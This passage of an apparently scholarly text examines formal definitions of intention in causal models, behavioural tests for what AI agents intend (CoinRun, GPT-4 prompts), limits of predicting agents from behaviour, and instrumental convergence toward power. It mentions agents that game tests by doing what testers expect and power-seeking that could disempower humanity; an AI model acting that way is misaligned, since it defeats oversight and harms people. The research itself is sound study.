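Liao had already objected to a similar argument in Kamm's earlier work, where she held that someone who intends an outcome will try other ways of producing it if the first one fails. In his counterexample, a guest at a party passes a tray of nuts to a mortal enemy who has asked for it, knowing that the enemy is fatally allergic to them. If the enemy decided not to eat the nuts, the guest would not try anything else. Liao thinks the guest clearly intends to kill. If he is right, someone can intend an outcome without being willing to try another way of producing it.

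Kamm's second test is also difficult to apply to the agents in these models. If such an agent would act given O but not without it, then acting with O must be worth more to it than acting without O. Having acted and found O missing, it would therefore accept any way of adding O that had no other effects. The host, for example, would take a small extra step to make the guests feel indebted, because this would save 15. Someone who acts because of an outcome but would refuse to take a further step to bring it about must care about how it comes about. A utility function can represent this only if the model has separate variables for an outcome that arises as a by-product and the same outcome produced on purpose. With the utilities given above, the host's preferences do not reflect Kamm's distinction.

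### How the results depend on the choice of variables

The result for the party example changes if we add a variable for whether guests come to the house. Throwing the party causes guests to come, and their presence causes both the fun and the mess, but their gratitude still depends on the host having thrown the party. Uninvited guests would also cause fun and mess, but they would not feel grateful to anyone.

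| Guaranteed without a party | Fun | Mess to clean up alone | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | No | No | 0 |
| Guests | Yes | Yes | −5 |
| Guests and gratitude | Yes | No | 10 |

Only the pair reaches 10, so the pair is minimal and the host now intends the gratitude. The host's options and preferences have not changed.

Kamm's bombing example works the same way. Suppose that keeping the facility out of action has a utility of 10 and the attack itself has a utility of −1, so attacking yields 9. If the model has separate variables for whether the facility is destroyed and whether it stays out of action, guaranteeing only the destruction yields 0 because the facility is soon rebuilt, and guaranteeing only the deaths yields 0 because the facility still stands. Guaranteeing both yields 10, so under Ward and colleagues' definition the attackers intentionally cause the deaths, contrary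 to Kamm's conclusion. If we omit the destruction variable and let the attack and the deaths directly determine whether the facility stays out of action, the deaths no longer belong to any minimal set.

Adding a variable that affects nothing can change which outcomes are intended. Suppose that there is a single utility node and that studying itself lowers the student's utility by 6, so that studying is worth 14 overall. If we guarantee the job, not studying is worth only 10, so the job is not intended. Now add a fair coin toss that affects nothing. If we guarantee good grades only on heads, not studying is worth half of 20, which is 10. If we also guarantee the job on tails, that adds half of 10, for a total of 15. Not studying is worth at least 14 only with both guarantees, so the student intentionally causes the job on tails. Swapping heads and tails shows that the student also intentionally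 causes it on heads.

The same trick works on the shortage when the bonus is 0.5. If an irrelevant variable divides the hard tasks into groups with probabilities 0.33 and 0.07, guaranteeing servers for the larger group makes not requesting worth 9.3, just short of the 9.5 from requesting. Guaranteeing the shortage as well then makes up the difference, so the shortage changes from a side effect to an intended outcome. One could avoid this by requiring a guarantee to treat settings alike when they differ only in irrelevant respects.

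These additions all create intentions. Adding a chance or utility variable cannot remove an intention if it leaves unchanged how the existing variables and total utility respond to one another. A set of outcomes that passed the intention test still passes, and its smaller subsets still fail, so it remains minimal. But an outcome that belonged to no such set may now form one with the new variable. Showing that an agent does not intend something is therefore harder than showing that it does, because an outcome that is unintended in one model may be intended in a more detailed one. The colleagues' shortage is still unintended in the original server model because it has no path to utility. The fee also stays unintended however we divide the settings or the utility, since guaranteeing it never makes the alternative better.

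Changing the structural functions can remove an intention as well as add one. Kamm argues that the bystander in the loop version of the trolley problem redirects the trolley because it will hit the man, but does not intend it to hit him. She treats the trolley's approach from the front and its return around the loop as two separate threats to the five. If the model includes both threats, the five survive only if the trolley both leaves the main line and hits the man. Guaranteeing the collision alone leaves the five facing the trolley from the front, whereas guaranteeing the diversion is enough to save them, because the collision follows from it. The bystander therefore does not intend the collision. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, a collision always saves the five, so the bystander does intend it.

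Liao rejects Kamm's description of the case because the bystander has just as much reason to stop the trolley from hitting the five from behind as from the front, so the aim is sensibly described as stopping it from hitting them at all. His objection is about what the bystander wants, but in a causal model it becomes an argument about which structural function is correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way and that people may disagree about which model is right.

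The control incentive on a variable X is less sensitive to the model's details than an intention is, because it depends only on how X responds to the decision and how utility responds to the decision and X together. Adding intermediate variables, or an irrelevant coin toss that the agent does not observe, changes neither response. For example, the host has a control incentive on gratitude whether or not the model includes a variable for the guests' arrival.

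However, the incentive depends on how we define X. With two redundant blocks of servers, B1 and B2, there is no incentive on either block, but there is one on a variable for having at least one of them. An analyst who lists an agent's resources one by one may therefore find no incentive on any of them and miss the strong one that appears when they are grouped by purpose.

### Which notion is closer to an instrumental goal

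*Agent Incentives* links instrumental goals to the control incentive, and Ward and colleagues also link them to intention. The examples of the fee and the redundant blocks suggest that intention is the better match, since getting a block of servers is one of the agent's goals and paying a fee is not. *Agent Incentives* partly concedes this, describing the earlier notion of intention from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues as "more refined" than the control incentive because it picks out only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. The paper's reservations are that this earlier notion lacks a proper formal definition and may not apply to every graph. Ward and colleagues' definition removes the first reservation.

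The student and host examples support the incentive test. The student's job is a goal in any ordinary sense, but the intention test identifies it only if the modeller has divided up the utility or the settings in the right way. The guests' gratitude is more debatable. If Kamm is right, it is a condition of the host's plan and not a goal, so the incentive test includes too much. But a host with these preferences would try to make sure the guests felt indebted, as we would expect of someone with an instrumental goal.

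Two changes bring the incentive closer to the ordinary idea. Counting only variables whose switch would lower utility excludes the fee, and testing sets of variables, as Carey does, includes the redundant blocks. The revised incentive would still include benefits that played no part in the agent's choice, such as the bonus of 0.5. Intention is therefore better for explaining why an agent chose one policy over another, provided that the explanation names the alternative. The incentive is better for predicting what the agent will protect once it has chosen. For example, a host who hears on the morning of the party that the guests are feeling ungrateful has a reason to respond, even if the host didn't plan the party to win their gratitude.

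## Reading intentions from behaviour

The calculations so far start from an agent's beliefs and utilities, but an outside observer usually knows neither. For example, nobody can inspect a trained neural network and read off that it values a finished task at ten times a fee. A log of past actions isn't enough to infer these beliefs and utilities, because all the effects of an action occur together. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, calls this the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes. People who practise a sport lose weight, get fit, live longer and win medals, so a record of who trains cannot show which of these they train for. Compagno proposes an experiment he calls interference, in which some athletes are barred from competitions to see whether they train less.

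Ward and colleagues also propose an experiment, but theirs guarantees the outcome instead of blocking it. If the agent then changes its behaviour, the outcome was among its reasons for acting as it did.

### The behavioural definition

The test requires an agent that responds to changes in its environment. *Discovering Agents* (2022) illustrates this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right to look for cheese. If someone moves the cheese so that it is probably on the left, and the mouse knows this, the mouse changes its rule for choosing a direction.

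Ward and colleagues represent such an agent by a policy oracle Γ, which gives the policy the agent would adopt under each intervention on the model M. These are pre-policy interventions, so the agent knows about the change when it chooses its policy. An oracle is robustly optimal if, for every intervention, the policy it gives maximises expected utility.

Definition 13 in their paper then replaces the comparison of utilities with a comparison of policies. Let π = Γ(M) be the agent's policy in the unchanged environment. The agent behaviourally intends to cause the outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y, such that

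- e is among the settings chosen for O,
- Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed as under π in the chosen settings), and
- no smaller choice of variables or settings changes the policy.

The definition does not involve a utility function, beliefs or a reference set. The table shows the definition applied to the server agent. The two middle columns explain the agent's choices, but an observer needs only the last column.

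| What the agent learns will happen anyway | Value of requesting | Value of not requesting | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 6 | Request |
| It holds the servers if the task is hard | 9 | 10 | Do not request |
| It finishes the task if the task is hard | 9 | 10 | Do not request |
| Its colleagues go without servers | 9 | 6 | Request |
| It pays the fee | 9 | 5 | Request |

The policy changes for the servers and the task but not for the shortage or the fee, which matches the earlier results.

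### When the two definitions agree

Theorem 14 states that behavioural intention coincides with the belief-based definition if the oracle is robustly optimal and breaks ties against the agent's original policy π, so that the agent keeps π over an alternative only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof depends on a guarantee never changing the value of π. The guaranteed outcomes are the ones π would have produced, so an agent that follows π gets the same outcomes with or without the guarantee. In the table, requesting has a value of 9 in every row.

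1. Suppose a guarantee makes the agent switch from π to π̂. Since the agent is robustly optimal, π̂ is worth at least as much as π in the changed environment. But π is worth the same there as in the original one. So π̂ with the guarantee is at least as good as π without it, which is the inequality in the belief-based definition.
2. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds for some alternative π̂. If π̂ is now strictly better than π, a robustly optimal agent abandons π. If the two are equal, the tie rule makes it abandon π.
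3. A guarantee therefore changes the policy exactly when it satisfies the inequality for some alternative. The same guarantees pass both tests, so the same ones are minimal.

Ward and colleagues include the first two steps in their proof but do not discuss minimality there. The third step works only if the reference set includes every policy the agent might switch to, and if different guarantees may be compared with different alternatives. The choice of reference set changes the result for Daniel, the philanthropist from the earlier example. Guaranteed schools would make him switch to Programme 2, but guaranteed clinics would change nothing, so by the behavioural test he intends only the schools. Compared with funding nothing, he intends both. An experimenter can get this second result by withdrawing Programme 2 before running the test. Daniel then keeps to Programme 1 if only one outcome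 is guaranteed, and funds nothing if both are.

The tie rule deals with indifferent agents. If the servers are free, requesting them might be worth 10 to the agent and not requesting them 6. Guaranteeing the servers raises the value of not requesting to 10. On the belief-based definition the agent intends to hold the servers, but it now has no reason to stop requesting them, and if it continued out of inertia it would look like an agent with no interest in servers. Experimenters can avoid relying on the rule by attaching a small fee to the action. With a fee of 0.1, the agent gains by stopping when the servers are guaranteed.

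Ties can also make the behavioural test attribute intentions that an agent does not have. Mr Jones, who cares only about green grass, has two optimal policies, "always on" and "on when dry". If he happened to switch from one to the other on hearing that the garden path would be slippery anyway, the test would count the slippery path as intended. The tie rule excludes this case because it requires his original policy to be strictly better than every alternative.

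Robust optimality is the more demanding condition. An agent that requests servers out of habit, whatever it is told, has no behavioural intentions. But Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, since any system that adapts to an intervention can satisfy it, including a thermostat that leaves the heating off when the room is going to be warm. They consider it more appropriate to attribute intentions to a system the better it can be modelled as maximising some utility.

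The condition need not require the agent to be right about the world. The proof also works if we calculate every expected utility in the agent's own model, provided that the agent understands the guarantee as the observer does. For example, the server agent that overestimates the chance of an easy task makes no request, to avoid the fee. If it is told that it won't have to pay the fee in any case, it will request servers, so the experiment correctly reveals its intention.

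### Two game agents and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the definition to existing systems in their 2024 paper. Their first case was CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which a player runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Studies led by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and Rohin Shah had found that an agent trained on such levels learned to reach the end and ignored coins elsewhere. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places learned to collect them.

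When experimenters put a coin directly in front of the first agent, it still went on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, since getting it made no difference to the agent's behaviour. The second agent stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so they conclude that it had intended to get the coin. They note that they could not check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, so the first result shows only that the coin by itself was not a sufficient reason for the agent to run to the end.

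Applying the definition to a trained network also requires deciding what counts as a policy. After training, a network is a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions, and in that sense its policy never changes. To treat it as a policy oracle, one has to count part of its input as information about which environment it is in. This information is the coin's position on the screen for the CoinRun agents and a sentence in the prompt for a language model.

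Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. In one exchange, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended chewing an aspirin unless they were allergic. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. Strictly, the outcome guaranteed in the second case was the ambulance, and the user's call was a means of getting one.

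In another exchange, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a great choice and dropped the hints. If the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting at bananas. The apple question serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 did not drop the hints merely because the user had named a fruit.

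A variant of the banana game was meant to test for an instrumental goal. The instructions now stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. This is weaker evidence than the first banana game, because the user said "monkey" in response to GPT-4's hint, so the exchange shows GPT-4 moving on to the next step of a plan. In a direct application of Definition 13, the user would have mentioned monkeys at the outset.

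The last case gave a doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 provided it. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user how to make explosives.

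Ward and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, GPT-4 did not connect the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. The added sentence corrected GPT-4's causal model, and the original translation was not an attempt to teach anyone about explosives. In the second, GPT-4 understood the text from the start, but the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. In that case, they think the intention to teach may have been real.

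A control like the apple could help here, with the user naming C-4 but not claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name would be enough to explain the refusal, and the guarantee would have revealed nothing. This would undermine the verdict on either reading, but would not show which reading was correct.

These exchanges are individual examples, not measured rates, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Later papers address parts of the problem. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests whether a model's action changes in the right direction when a decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes. The decisive facts concern the agent's reasons, its memory, vetoes on its actions and its own continuation. The model must answer with one of six action codes, and the researchers fix the correct code in advance,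 so a persuasive explanation earns no credit. An agent that failed such a test would be unlikely to meet Definition 13, but passing would not show which outcomes the agent acts for. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to designs rather than models' behaviour, asking whether an algorithm has its structure because of the outcome it causes.

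### How the test can mislead

The sentence in the translation case does more than guarantee an outcome. Other sentences may change a model's behaviour without conveying anything relevant. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about moves on a grid at 240 points and added one sentence. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. If the wording of guarantees alone has a similar effect, someone who tries ten irrelevant guarantees has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one change (1 − 0.904¹⁰), and may report an intention the model doesn't have.

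Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, whereas policies in these causal models are deterministic. It is therefore better to run the prompt many times with the guarantee and many times with a neutral sentence of similar form, then compare how often each changes the behaviour. The experimenter still has to decide which differences count as a change. Ward and colleagues treated GPT-4's policy as changed if its answers differed in meaning.

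One way to handle limited evidence is to generate more cases automatically. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores an agent's recorded behaviour with an "intention quotient" and measures how much agency the agent had in the situation. If the agency is too low, or the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method generates and scores similar scenarios until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

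More trials do not help if the observer and the agent have different causal models. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations of its Claude models. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet. An observer who knew this would model Claude's actions as affecting real computers. If Claude believed its instructions, its own causal model contained no such effects, and it could not have intended them in Ward and colleagues' sense.

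The agent may also doubt the guarantee. Suppose someone tells the server agent that it will get servers anyway if the task is hard, and the agent believes this with probability q. Not requesting is then worth 6 + 4q, and requesting is still worth 9, so the agent stops requesting only if q is above 0.75. An agent that is 70% confident keeps requesting, and so appears not to care about servers. An agent that suspects a test may also choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of.

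Even with a perfectly rational and trusting agent, the number of guarantees to check grows quickly. For each variable, the observer can choose any set of settings in which to guarantee it, including none. With n variables and k settings this gives 2ⁿᵏ − 1 possible guarantees. The server example has four chance variables and two settings, so there are 255. Ten variables and ten settings give about 10³⁰.

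An incomplete search can miss intentions. Alice still donates to charity if any one of her three benefits is certain, so testing the benefits one at a time would suggest that she intends none of them. Even so, if guaranteeing an outcome changes the policy, some part of that outcome must have mattered to the agent. A guarantee that leaves the policy unchanged is much less informative.

Many guarantees are also hard to carry out. To provide servers only when the task is hard, the experimenter has to know how hard it is, which even the agent may not know. Guaranteeing servers in every setting is easier and is often sufficient to change the policy, but it does not show in which settings the agent needed them.

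### What behaviour can reveal about an agent's model

Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough to its prompts for Theorem 14 to hold approximately. In support, they cite Richens and Everitt (2024), who prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can perform optimally under a sufficiently large range of changes to its environment only if it has learned a causal model of that environment. The proof shows how to work out this model from the agent's policies under all these changes.

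The method is to find the points where the agent's best choice changes. Suppose an observer knows the server agent's utilities but not its probability p for an easy task. The observer announces that someone will make the task easy with probability q and will otherwise leave it alone. Requesting then has an expected utility of 9, and not requesting has an expected utility of 10 × (q + (1 − q)p). If the agent stops requesting when q passes 0.75, the two expected utilities are equal at q = 0.75, so p is 0.6.

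One such experiment is not enough if the observer does not know the utilities. An agent with p = 0.5 and a fee worth 1.25 would also switch at 0.75. The observer can tell the two agents apart by making the task easy with probability q and hard otherwise. Then p no longer matters, and the agents switch at 0.9 and 0.875. Richens and Everitt avoid this problem by assuming that the utility function is known.

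Their theorem applies to "almost all" environments. The exceptions require exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much utility varies but not its average. If an agent is only nearly optimal, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when that shortfall is small. The observer may be unable to detect weak causal links. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect a smaller range of changes to still reveal part of the model.

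Another assumption matters more for intention. The 2024 theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment, such as labelling a picture. But an agent can intend an outcome in its environment only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The theorem therefore excludes the cases for which Ward and colleagues cite it. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that adaptable agents must learn a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They also give an algorithm for extracting causal knowledge from a policy oracle.

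Agents with a narrower range of abilities need not have a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can be optimal at tasks that require looking only one step ahead without learning the probabilities that its actions will lead from one state to another. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn from reward without a model. In the philosopher Antony Duff's legal account of intent, to intend an outcome a person must want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Training makes a model-free agent more likely to choose acts that led to reward, which resembles acting on a belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, since an agent without a model does not know whether the outcome is possible from its current state.

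### What past behaviour leaves open

Ceriscioli and Mohan's observer sees how the agent responds to a wide range of changes. Most observers have records from only one or a few environments, and would like to predict how the agent would respond to a guarantee without running the experiment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that such predictions are often impossible, even for an agent that maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

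In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Types 1 and 4 have a blood pressure indicator of 1, and the others have 0. The AI now has to treat patients who take a second drug that sets the indicator to 1 for every type. The table shows which types recover under each of two causal models the AI might have learned.

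| Situation | Treatment | Who recovers in model A | Who recovers in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | 0 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Without the second drug | 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| With the second drug | 0 | 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| With the second drug | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4 |

Without the drug, the two models agree about every patient, so no amount of data from that environment could distinguish them. With the drug, an AI that uses model A chooses treatment 1, which cures 80% of patients instead of 20%. An AI that uses model B chooses treatment 0, which cures 80% instead of 40%. The models can disagree because patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never had an indicator of 1 in the original data.

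The paper's Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest setting, utility lies between 0 and 1, the agent observes nothing before deciding, and an intervention fixes a variable Z at the value z. Cases in which Z would have been z anyway keep their recorded utility, while in all other cases the utility could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer can rule out decision d* only if some other decision d is better even when we assign 0 to all of d's unknown cases and 1 to all of d*'s. For the medical AI, treatment 0 could be worth anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and treatment 1 anything from 0.4 to 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

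The same reasoning applies to guarantees. The server agent has servers whenever it requests them and never otherwise, so its records contain no case of an agent that has servers without having requested them, which is the case the intention test concerns. Once the servers are guaranteed, not requesting them could have any value to the agent. Without further assumptions, the log cannot show whether the agent would stop requesting, however long it is. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about part of the causal structure narrow the possibilities. Observing the agent in several environments also helps.

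If the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, then no record of its past behaviour can rule out any decision, so a vague announcement is useless for testing intentions. Past behaviour also can't rule out any decision if the utility in the records may have nothing to do with the one the agent has internalised. The observer therefore needs some idea of what the agent values.

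Some questions about an agent's aims cannot be answered from its behaviour in its original environment. Bellot and colleagues define an AI as intending to be fair, with respect to an attribute such as gender, if its own causal model implies that changing a person's attribute would not have changed the expected utility of the decision. If a decision yields an average utility of 0.7 for one group, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI could believe that a change of group would have changed the utility by anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the AI does not intend to be fair. The range also always has a width of 1, so the observer can never conclude that the AI comes close to being fair.

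### Placing the agent outside the model

The methods above all treat the decision as a variable in the causal model. Compagno and Zennaro instead keep the agent outside the model and use two copies of it, one for what would have happened without the agent and one for what an observer sees. They choose a variable X for the agent to act on, a goal variable Y downstream of it, and a rule f. An *intentional intervention* then takes two steps:

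1. Copy the model, and give both copies the same background values.
2. In the second copy, replace the structural function of X with f(y), where y is the value of Y in the first copy.

The result is called a *structural final model*. The agent's purpose appears as an arrow from Y in the first copy to X in the second. The two copies share the same background values, on the assumption that the agent acts before circumstances change.

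This construction can help detect an agent that nobody knew was there. In the paper's simulation, mild weather and a running heater each add 1 to a room's temperature, and each occurs half the time, independently of the other. The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would otherwise be below 0.5, and off if not. The four cases below are equally likely.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
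|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Cold | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Mild | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Mild | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

With the agent present, the heater is on half the time in cold weather and never in mild weather. The causal graph has no arrow between weather and heater, so this correlation suggests that an agent is controlling the heater, though the graph may instead be missing an arrow. A lack of correlation would not rule out an agent, because an agent that acted at random, or exactly as the system would have done anyway, would not create a correlation.

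The agent's rule is odd in the second row of the table, where the room would have been warm because the heater was on, but the agent turns the heater off and the room becomes cold. Overall, the room is cold a quarter of the time with or without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro do not require agents to be rational, and their method detects this agent because it responds to the temperature, whether or not it succeeds in raising it. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent would not intend to warm the room, since leaving the heater alone works just as well.

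Compagno and Zennaro test a possible goal by setting its variable to any value, so they can block an outcome as well as guarantee it, while Ward and colleagues can only guarantee it. The difference matters for Kamm's party host, who holds the party if the guests are certain to feel grateful but cancels it if they are certain not to. Compagno and Zennaro's method would count gratitude as a goal because the host's action depends on it. Guaranteeing gratitude would not show this dependence, because it leaves the host's behaviour unchanged.

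They object that a variable for the agent's intention creates a loop. This is true of the graph they draw, in which the temperature influences the intention, the intention influences the heater, and the heater influences the temperature, but not of models with decision and utility variables. *Agent Incentives* defines an influence diagram as a graph without loops in which no arrows leave a utility variable, so no outcome can influence the decision that produces it.

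Goals enter an influence model in another way, through the choice of policy. *Discovering Agents* makes this explicit by adding separate nodes for the rules that govern each variable. In the mouse example, an arrow runs from the node for the cheese's probable location to the node for the mouse's decision rule. The mouse chooses its direction because of where it expects to find cheese, not because finding it later causes the choice. Compagno and Zennaro's own model avoids a loop in a similar way, by making the action depend on what would have happened rather than on what does happen.

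Their other objection, that a decision variable hides the difference between the system's own behaviour and the agent's interference, is stronger. An influence model partly preserves this difference, because it has no rule for the decision until someone supplies a policy, and one can compare the results of different policies. But it does not specify how the decision variable would behave without an agent, such as a heater switching on and off by itself. Working out whether an agent is present at all requires that baseline. It is less important for an AI system whose designers already know which decisions it makes and want to know why it makes them.

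## Power and resources as intended outcomes

The server agent wants servers because it needs them for a hard task, but agents with very different tasks would find them useful too. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, which include survival, resources, information, better cognitive abilities and protection of one's final goals from tampering. Most of these are ways of gaining power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. If the thesis is true, we can predict some of what an agent will try to get without knowing its final goal.

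### Useful, pursued, and pursued too far

Bostrom's statement of the thesis infers what agents will do from what would help them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it into two claims and adds a third:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
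- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: these agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Arguments that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depend on the third claim, and Thorstad thinks their defenders have mostly supported the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too, so Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught.

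These claims correspond only roughly to the formal notions. A graph with a path from the decision through power to utility admits an incentive on power. This is weaker than Goal Realization, because the path does not show whether power would help, harm or make no difference. If a given model has an instrumental control incentive on power, the agent's influence over its power does affect utility. If more power also means more utility, that model is one instance of Goal Realization, which generalises over many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is about behaviour and corresponds to the intention of a particular agent following a particular policy. The server agent shows that power can help an agent that does not pursue it. When the task is easy with probability 0.95, free servers would still help the agent, but it does not request any.

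Catastrophic Goal Pursuit has no counterpart, because neither notion comes in degrees. How much power an agent takes depends on how quickly the value of additional power falls and on how much utility the agent gives up to get it. Suppose that servers come in blocks, that each block works with probability 0.5, and that a hard task needs one working block. The first block then adds 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2 to expected utility, and each further block adds half as much as the one before. An agent that loses 0.8 utility per block takes two blocks, one that loses 0.008 takes eight, and one that loses nothing takes every block in the pool.

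All three agents have the same task and intend to hold servers. What they lose by taking servers can include any weight they give to their colleagues' needs, and Thorstad's scruples about the bank can be counted in the same way. In this example, an agent with even modest concern for others stops taking servers early. An argument from Goal Pursuit to catastrophe has to claim either that this concern will be close to zero or that further power will stay valuable enough to outweigh it.

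### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goal

Tarsney asks how much of the thesis one can prove with almost no assumptions about what the agent wants. The agent moves through a decision tree, where its choices determine some branches and chance determines others, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A plan for the whole tree produces a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. Every branch therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from later, and Tarsney considers a position more powerful if this set is larger.

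Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals with a random utility function. Its distribution must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any range of utility functions, and must give probability zero to complete indifference. A "random agent" maximises expected utility for a function drawn from this distribution and picks at random between equally good options. Tarsney then proves results about how random agents choose between two branches under four definitions of "larger".

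| One branch gives more power if its set of lotteries... | A random agent chooses that branch |
|---|---|
| contains the other set and something more | more often than not |
| contains the other set and extends beyond it in every direction | with probability 1 |
| contains the other set and something more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least half the time |
| extends beyond the other set in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more often than not |

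The first row is easy to check in a small case. Suppose the outcomes are tea, coffee and water. One branch leads to tea, and the other leads to a choice between tea and coffee. Leaving aside exact ties, half of all random agents prefer coffee to tea and take the second branch. The other half will choose tea either way, so they pick a branch at random with equal probability, and half of them also take the second. That means 75% of agents take the second branch, which gives them more power.

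However, a third of the agents on that branch have no use for the extra option. By Ward and colleagues' definition, they do not intend to have it, because the other branch was already just as good for them. Predicting that an agent will probably end up with more power therefore does not show that it intends to.

In the second row, the larger set surrounds the smaller one. The larger set therefore contains a slightly better lottery than whichever one the agent likes best in the smaller set, with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. All-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power come close to giving the agent a larger set of this kind, because they improve the odds of success at nearly anything.

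Both results are mathematically simple, and Tarsney defends them against the charge of triviality. They imply that agents may accept losses or risks to gain power. They also cover several traditional candidates for instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually get by doing nothing, so survival doesn't usually shrink the set of available lotteries. Free information never shrinks it, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

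Relabelling outcomes is meant to allow comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the conclusion. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down gives a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up matches the first lottery from going down. Going down also offers a second lottery, so it gives more power in the sense of the third row. But with or without that extra lottery, agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and agents with the opposite preference go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

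Real choices usually involve gaining some abilities and losing others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. The proof compares an ability to prevent an outcome with an ability to promote one. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

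| Agent | Ability to prevent one outcome | Ability to promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Most agents will choose prevention if most are easy to please, and promotion if most are hard to please. To predict a new agent's likely choice, one has to know something about the process that gave it its goals.

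The prediction is firmer when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Whether an attempt to gain it is worthwhile still depends on the agent's chance of success and its alternatives. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 0.9, its worst is worth 0.1, and its present prospects are worth 0.5. (These are the averages for the best, the worst and an even lottery if we draw utilities for nine outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.) If failure brings the worst outcome, the agent makes the attempt when its chance of success is above 50%. If its present prospects are worth 0.8, it needs a chance above 87.5%.

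Tarsney similarly argues that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts a lot about an AI system that has a good chance of near-absolute power, as one with vastly superhuman abilities might. In Tarsney's view, the thesis may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives.

### Where the goals come from

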